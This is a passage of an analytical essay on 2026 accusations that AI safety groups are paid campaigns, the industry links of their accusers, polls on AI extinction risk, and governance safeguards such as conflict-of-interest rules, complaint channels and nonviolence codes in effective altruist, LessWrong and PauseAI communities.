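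An adviser's background also matters when the question is what people should want. Two plans might be equally good at preventing extinction but differ on who governs afterwards, or on whether AI systems should eventually replace humans. Williams, who fears AI himself, distrusts effective altruists on this point. Measurements won't settle it, so the public has a fair interest in knowing what its advisers hope will happen.

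### The accusers' own connections

The groups that accuse AI safety of being a paid campaign also have financial backers. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X from dozens of accounts, and sorted them into nine types of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or industry political groups such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action.

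Johnston leads the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for stricter safeguards at AI companies and publishes Model Republic, where the analysis appeared. He grants that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too. He also says that some heavy posters had no known link to the industry, that the links of others were uncertain, and that a few were on the left and thought the fear of AI was industry hype. Because he looked for accounts pushing these arguments, he can say which of them posted most and when, but not what share of all the criticism came from the industry. A famous resignation that simply annoyed thousands of people would also produce a sudden rise in criticism.

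So this analysis is about as strong as Wang's. Later reports are stronger because they concern control and payment. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reports that, according to a company filing, two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action are senior executives at the venture capital firm Sacks founded. Directors can decide what an organisation does, which a shared donor or a former colleague can't. Hashim's employer, Transformer, also has a stake here, since the nonprofit that publishes it takes money from donors who worry about AI.

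Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) followed the tracking links in influencers' posts. It concluded that the marketing firm Urban Legend had probably paid more than 80 of them, over more than a year, to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts showed no sign of sponsorship, but one identified its sponsor as Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Urban Legend declined to comment. Most of its campaigns had nothing to do with AI, and the clients' identities are largely inferred.

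The case against AI safety lacks evidence of hidden payment. Nobody has shown that Sankar, Wang or the Foundation for Freedom Online took hidden payments, and their arguments would need an answer even if they had.

Critics are right that the safety side is rich and organised. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that committees favouring AI safety or populist opposition to AI spent $44.4 million in the 2026 midterm elections, while committees of the technology right spent $27.9 million. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

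### What the attacks did to credibility

The most quoted figure that month came from an online poll that the firm Public First ran for Politico from 13 to 15 September. It found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from a Russian state agency, gives the breakdown. Destruction was almost certain according to 17 per cent, while 46 per cent called the risk large or moderate, 15 per cent called it small, 7 per cent said there was none and the rest did not know. The report gives no sample size, but with 1,000 respondents the margin of error would be about three points, which would still leave a majority.

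Headlines overstated the result. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described a belief about risk as terror, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described it as fear. Someone can consider a risk moderate without being afraid of it. In the same poll, 48 per cent agreed with pausing the development of more advanced systems, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue.

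Other pollsters asked different questions, so their results can't be combined with Politico's to show a trend. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about concern for human survival. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) asked how serious the risks of AI are. Only YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers over several years.

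| Poll | Date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | Risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| YouGov, for The Economist | 18–21 September 2026 | Seriousness of AI's risks | "Very serious": Democrats 53%, independents 45%, Republicans 29% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
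| YouGov | 2023 and September 2026 | AI ending humanity | Concerned: liberals from 42% to 61%, conservatives from 45% to 44% |

Forlini observed that worry about AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign, and doubted that the campaign was working. The polls can't settle this, because Coxon's warning, the company leaders' appeals and the attacks all arrived within about a week, and there was no comparison group of voters who missed one of them. A 10-point rise in concern, for example, could mean that the warnings added 15 points and the attacks removed 5, that the warnings added 10 and the attacks had no effect, or that the warnings added 5 and the attacks backfired and added another 5. Many of Politico's respondents may also have answered before they heard about the attacks, since Trump spoke to Huang on the second of the three days.

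The gap between liberals and conservatives is what we might expect if attacks from a Republican White House kept conservatives' concern from rising with everyone else's. But the gap opened at some point in a three-year period, and the attacks on effective altruism had lasted only a few weeks. Conservatives may instead have trusted Trump more to handle AI.

All of these questions are also about AI, but the attacks were aimed at people. A voter can believe that AI might kill everyone and still think effective altruists are frauds. To measure the damage, a pollster could show Sankar's accusation to half of a random sample, then ask everyone how much they trust safety researchers and whether they support particular laws, much as Zhang did with *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden.

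Johnston thinks the accusations have won over several politicians and the White House, though the White House already opposed regulation and may only have found a new way to say so. According to Hashim and Irwin, by mid-October a body called the Super Intelligence Force had commissioned a report on AI risks, including whether people can keep control of models, and had told Emil Michael to set up an incident reporting system. Safety advocates had wanted such a system for years, and a month earlier Michael had called the thinking behind their cause dystopian.

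## What protects a community, and at what cost?

Safety groups can make capture harder and accusations of it easier to check, though they can't stop opponents from calling them a front. Hardly anyone has tested safeguards inside an AI risk community. A few of the usual ones have support from experiments or company records in other settings, and the others rest on common sense and a handful of cases.

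### Telling newcomers first

A group that states its real aim before people commit can't recruit for that aim under another name, which CFAR in effect did until 2016. HIC, the grassroots campaign that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, states its aim in its call for volunteers. The post lists principles that most people would accept, such as making companies responsible for harm, and then the campaign's final goal, a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people can't control. A parent who joins because of concerns about chatbots knows from the start that the organisers want this agreement.

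A community that tells newcomers which causes it excludes will lose some recruits, since nearly a third of effective altruists surveyed doubted that they would have joined a movement without their favourite causes. Those who do join may stay longer. Jean Phillips (1998) combined studies of employers who told applicants about the bad side of a job as well as the good, and found that the people they hired were slightly less likely to quit. Volunteers are not employees, but most safeguards have weaker evidence behind them.

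People also need the information before they make a major commitment. PauseAI invites people to a session about its work after they sign up, which is early enough because signing up commits them to very little. The same session would come too late for someone who had already moved to Berkeley.

### Votes and rival memberships

Waiting periods, quorums and bans on belonging to rival organisations make organised entry harder. A year's wait before voting would have kept last-minute recruits from voting in the Sierra Club's 2004 election, but would hardly have hindered Militant, whose supporters stayed in the Labour Party for decades.

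Small groups may get more from a quorum. If a student society's elections need ten people in the room, a bloc of four friends has to bring in six others, who may vote against them. But if only four people ever turn up, the society can't elect anyone, and last year's committee stays in office.

A ban on rival memberships would be unreasonable in AI safety, where one person may use LessWrong, volunteer for PauseAI and give through an effective altruist fund. It makes more sense to ask candidates for office to declare their other memberships, and to forbid only acting on another organisation's instructions. This is a judgement supported by a few historical cases. Such a rule also has to be enforced, and Labour had a suitable clause for years before it was willing to use it.

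A group can also limit how much control a takeover would bring. PauseAI's *Organization* page describes national groups that typically have their own legal entity, website and local strategy, while an international body runs the main site and social media accounts. People who took over one national group would not control the others. But the others would have less power to stop that group from embarrassing them, and the international body would still be the part most worth taking over.

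### Declared interests

The best-documented case of reform in these communities is Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, with about a dozen projects under them. Before FTX collapsed, *Bad omens in current EA governance* complained that a single board could influence organisations that looked independent of one another. The post's author first thought this arrangement was meant to control the movement's strategy, but later concluded that it was meant to share services and oversight.

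The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, investigated the British charity. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that two trustees also had roles in Sam Bankman-Fried's philanthropy, so it was unclear at any given time whether they were acting for the charity or for his philanthropy. The charity did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before FTX failed. The regulator found no evidence that anyone had failed to manage a conflict over FTX's money or acted against the charity's interests.

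Zach Robinson became head of Effective Ventures' American charity in January 2023. Robinson (2024), in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, says that every member of both boards has since left, for various reasons, and that full-time chief executives took over decisions the boards used to make. Trustees now fill in forms about their investments, gifts and close relationships, and declare any conflict of interest whenever the board votes. Staff check the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000 and keep a list of people whose money they will refuse. At least one project decided not to approach a donor as a result.

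Robinson doubts that these checks, the reform that FTX most directly inspired, would have caught Bankman-Fried. The screening tool relies mainly on legal cases and existing reports of misconduct, and he thinks that finding the fraud would have taken at least an expert audit of FTX. The checks may still work against donors with a worse reputation.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can even backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration. Taking the conflicted person out of the decision avoids this problem, because nobody has to estimate how biased they are.

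But recusal also has drawbacks. People who understand the movement well enough to govern it usually have friends and former employers throughout it, so they may often have to recuse themselves. The British board had three members when Robinson wrote, so if one stepped out, the other two could deadlock. He also worried that trustees were now withdrawing from more decisions than they needed to, which deprived the charity of their knowledge.

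### Did the reforms work?

The Charity Commission concluded that the trustees had corrected the weaknesses at the earliest opportunity. That conclusion deserves some weight because the Commission is an outside body with legal powers. But it was checking that sensible rules now existed, and nobody has yet seen how trustees apply them when another donor offers tens of millions of dollars.

The movement's own review, which Julia Wise, Ozzie Gooen and Sam Donald reported on in November 2023, was small. It took about two person-months and included interviews with about 20 people. They found few clear improvements, because ideas that some thoughtful people liked often seemed harmful to others. They regretted first calling the project a "taskforce", which made it sound more official than it was. They also wanted a full investigation of the movement's links to FTX, but knew of nobody doing one.

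The law firm's investigation of Effective Ventures and related work cost more than $750,000, but the charity did not publish the details. Robinson argued against a wider public inquiry because he expected that people with something to reveal would talk only in confidence, leaving the report too vague to restore trust. Gooen thought there had been no such inquiry because the job belonged to no existing organisation, and because the funders "are often the most powerful actors, and don't like being investigated".

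When Robinson told readers of the Washington Post that effective altruists would not be fooled again, a commenter under *Recent and upcoming media related to EA* said the article rang "quite hollow". However, Zach and Oscar report in *Building sustainable momentum* that engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025. People might have come back because they trusted the reforms, or because they were worried about AI and had never heard of the reforms.

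### More than one donor

Wise and her colleagues thought having a wider range of funders was more clearly good than most of the other ideas, but harder to achieve. It helps protect against capture through money, because a group that can survive losing a grant is freer to displease the funder. In 2022 some projects at Effective Ventures spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but never sent. The charity now requires projects to keep reserves.

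Reserves and extra donors help only if the money wouldn't all disappear at once. Suppose a group has four donors, each with a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of losing all four is one in 10,000. If all four hold most of their wealth in Anthropic shares and would stop giving if the price collapsed, the chance could be close to one in ten, about the same as with a single donor. They might also share an interest in what the group says about Anthropic.

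The break-up of Effective Ventures shows that legal entities are much easier to separate than people and money. In late 2023 the boards decided to turn its projects into independent organisations, partly so that a scandal at one would no longer endanger the rest. Robinson expected this to take up to two years. In its accounts for the year to June 2025, EV UK (2025) still expected to need most of another year. Open Philanthropy helped to pay for the separation, including $460,000 for the Centre in one of its 2024 grants. When 80,000 Hours became independent, its new board included an employee of Open Philanthropy and the Centre's chief operating officer. The legal risk is now better contained, but a determined critic could still trace much the same connections between the organisations.

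### Complaints that leaders can't bury

A complaint channel works against a leader who controls what members hear about one another, as Brent Dill did at Black Lotus, but only if it leads to someone the leader can't dismiss. Effective Ventures already had a whistleblowing policy, but some staff may not have known about it. It now has several contacts, anonymous forms that go straight to the boards, and independent advice for British staff. It also rewrote its misconduct rules after allegations of sexual misconduct against a trustee.

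The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the movement's community health team, which handles many complaints about members. *Two things that I think could make the community better* argued that the team should be moved out of the Centre, because people may not trust it with complaints about the Centre itself. PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* rightly says that an independent route "must always be available" for complaints about senior leaders, but it lists the outside contact as "to be confirmed".

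Evidence from business supports internal reporting channels. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied more than a million internal reports at American companies and found that firms whose staff used the system more later had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Well-run firms may encourage more reports, so this doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits or fines. A channel also costs money, attracts some malicious complaints and can't guarantee complete secrecy, because an investigator may have to reveal who complained.

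Effective Ventures restricted public criticism when members most wanted information. After FTX collapsed, the organization's lawyers warned that anything staff said could be used in a lawsuit, and for several months employees and trustees needed approval before speaking publicly about FTX. Robinson remains unsure whether the policy was a mistake, since it may have prevented undeserved lawsuits. But he thinks it left people unable to work out what had happened and contributed to a loss of trust in the movement's leaders.

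### Being able to leave

Brennan's interviews suggest that someone who can leave a high-demand group without losing their home, income and friends is much harder to trap. The evidence is thin, but the following precautions have few drawbacks. An employer shouldn't also be the landlord, contracts shouldn't forbid former staff to criticise, and young recruits should keep some friends who have no opinion about AI. If someone needs two months to find another job and room, and their living expenses are $3,500 a month, $7,000 in savings lets them leave immediately.

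Members who live apart so that they can leave easily give up cheap shared housing and may miss the fun of living with colleagues. Easy exit also protects individuals more reliably than it protects the community's character. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may go first instead of staying to complain. The group then loses the members best able to improve it, much as in evaporative cooling.

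### LessWrong's norm on politics

LessWrong's best-known safeguard is *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, which Yudkowsky published in February 2007, before the site existed. He argues that people treat political arguments as soldiers, defending every argument on their own side and attacking every argument on the other, because anything else feels like treason. He complained about a standard AI problem about whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, is a pacifist. The problem is meant to teach students about conflicting rules, but he thought the choice of Nixon distracted them and might make Republicans feel unwelcome. He suggested that writers who need a political example use Louis XVI.

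Yudkowsky also thought that people should apply their reasoning to politics, but that politics was a terrible subject to learn on. The norm that grew from the essay was stricter. In December 2020 a newcomer asked about the community's politics in *Where does this community lean politically?* (Madeven1335, 2020), and other users voted the question down to minus 10. Both people who answered mentioned a "soft ban" on the subject, and one called a first post about politics a "red flag".

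LessWrong now discourages some political posts but does not ban politics. The moderator Raemon explains in *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* (2025) that users may argue that a candidate or project would do good or harm. Moderators discourage posts that rally support or try to change what people on the site feel free to say, mainly by keeping them off the front page. Raemon, who was not speaking for the rest of the staff, writes that LessWrong "definitely should not be synonymous with a political agenda". The EA Forum similarly keeps posts for or against particular candidates off its homepage.

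LessWrong's staff won't promote an organised faction's appeals, so the faction has little reason to flood the site. Readers can also discuss probability without first learning everyone's view of abortion, which reduces issue bundling. A user who considered it a red flag when someone's first post was political contrasted LessWrong with sites where one side gets its people appointed as moderators and a 60:40 split becomes 95:5 within three years.

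There is decent evidence for the essay's premise. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) asked Americans to interpret a table of figures. When the figures concerned a skin cream, people who were good with numbers usually got the answer right. When the same figures concerned gun control, people did much better if the right answer suited their politics, and the most numerate were the most divided. Attempts to replicate that last finding have had mixed results. None of these studies tested a forum rule, and nobody has compared LessWrong with a similar site that welcomed politics. It is still reasonable to infer from how people behave elsewhere that the norm keeps discussion usable.

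The objection to avoiding politics is that members who do so for years will be bad at it when they need it. Someone who has practised only on historical examples such as Louis XVI may have no idea how to judge a candidate for Congress. Raemon, for example, gave to Carrick Flynn's campaign in 2022 while feeling "kinda skeezy" about it, because the reasoning had amounted to little more than that Flynn was an effective altruist. In 2025 Raemon gave $7,000 to Alex Bores with more confidence, because Bores had already got an AI safety bill through New York's legislature. A candidate's legislative record is better evidence than membership of the same movement, and it is harder to fake.

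Raemon proposes that individual watchdogs research candidates privately while a campaign is raising money and publish their findings afterwards. They would work separately from the people who rally donors and would also watch for small compromises in the network itself. But the most useful information about a politician's character comes from former colleagues who want to stay anonymous, and powerful people can sue or retaliate.

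The two claims about the norm are compatible. A forum can be better for having little party politics while its members are worse prepared for Washington, and they can learn politics elsewhere. Raemon suggests another forum for rallying. However, the evidence that members are unprepared is mostly anecdotal, and plenty of people who never read LessWrong have also given money to bad candidates. A subtler drawback is that people who seldom discuss politics may not notice the political assumptions they share. The norm does little to guard against these assumptions, since people can spread them without breaking it.

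### How campaign groups draw the line

Campaigners need sharper boundaries than a forum does, because a single crime can define them in public. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that federal prosecutors had charged a 20-year-old man, who they say then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt, but some technology figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. Gunfire followed within three days (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, 2026). Transformer reported that police arrested two people over the shooting, neither with any known connection to the first suspect, and released them pending investigation.

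Online commentators called the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. He had no role in the group and had attended no events, and PauseAI banned him after the attack. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) attributes the same figures to PauseAI, so it doesn't independently confirm them. But PauseAI is unlikely to have invented them, because Discord and the police can check them. PauseAI also volunteered the awkward detail that a moderator had begun deleting his messages before colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

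The group's ban on illegal activity predates the attack, since Transformer had reported it the previous year. Under PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct*, people at its demonstrations pledge to stay nonviolent, obey the law and follow police instructions that don't conflict with their rights or safety. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* sets out penalties that rise from an informal talk to a permanent ban and referral to the authorities. Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for civil disobedience, also demands nonviolence in its *Rebel Agreement* (2024), but it tells members to protect one another's identities and not to talk to the police unless trained. These rules suit people who expect to be arrested, but they could make members slower to report someone dangerous.

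PauseAI gives up civil disobedience, which has worked for other movements, and loses the people who want to practise it. In return, it was able to show within hours that the attack broke its rules. Those rules can't prevent such an attack, because they only constrain people who want to stay in the group. PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make violence less likely by giving frightened people something constructive to do. That is plausible. If the accused man is guilty, two years on PauseAI's server did not stop him, but nobody can count the people it may have calmed down.

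### Purges and loyalty tests

Fear of infiltrators can do more damage than the infiltrators themselves. Suppose 10 of a group's 1,000 members are working for someone else, and its leaders can spot 8 of them but also wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the other members. They will accuse about 58 people, about 50 of them innocent. Real leaders are unlikely to be that accurate, and the innocent people they suspect will often be the ones who argue with them.

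The American Civil Liberties Union made a mistake in 1940 when it barred supporters of totalitarian movements from its governing bodies and expelled Elizabeth Gurley Flynn, one of its founders, from its board. The main charge was that she belonged to the Communist Party, which her colleagues had known when they re-elected her the year before. The organisation rescinded the decision in 1976, twelve years after her death. By then the Senate's Church Committee had found that the FBI exploited the same fear by spreading false rumours that loyal members of radical groups were informers. A group that expels people on suspicion makes it easy for its enemies to remove its best organisers.

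Experiments suggest that groups without dissenters tend to make worse decisions. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) divided information about job candidates among the members of three-person groups, then asked each group to choose a candidate. Groups that began by disagreeing found the best candidate more often than groups that began in agreement, even when every member's first choice had been wrong. The disagreement made them share more of what they knew.

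There is no good evidence of a mass purge in the AI risk communities, but some of their safeguards could be misused. Effective Ventures reviews prospective trustees' social media posts, asks them about possible controversies and lets the heads of its projects object. This should catch some reckless people, but it could just as easily exclude an outspoken critic. PauseAI's protesters promise to avoid statements that may undermine the movement's "message or reputation", and a thin-skinned organiser could use that promise against anyone who complained. The advice to keep other causes out of safety work would become a loyalty test if employers applied it to private opinions.

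Richard Ngo, who criticises the field from within, describes a possible example in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*. He says that Resolution, an alignment organisation, withdrew a job offer because of "vague concerns" about him. During the interviews, he had given it a document criticising plans to automate alignment research. This is only his side, and he doesn't claim that the document was the reason. An employer can also have good reasons that would be unkind or unlawful to publish. But giving only vague reasons has a drawback even when the decision is right, because other critics can't tell what they would have to avoid saying.

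Labour's inquiry into Militant suggests a better standard, which is to judge members by their conduct. The inquiry objected to Militant being a secret organisation, not to its Marxist opinions. This standard leaves room for members who hold unpopular views but follow the rules. Letting outsiders see who has been excluded and why also helps. LessWrong publishes a log of the comments its moderators delete, the users they restrict and the posts they reject, often with a reason, so anyone who suspects a purge can check the record.
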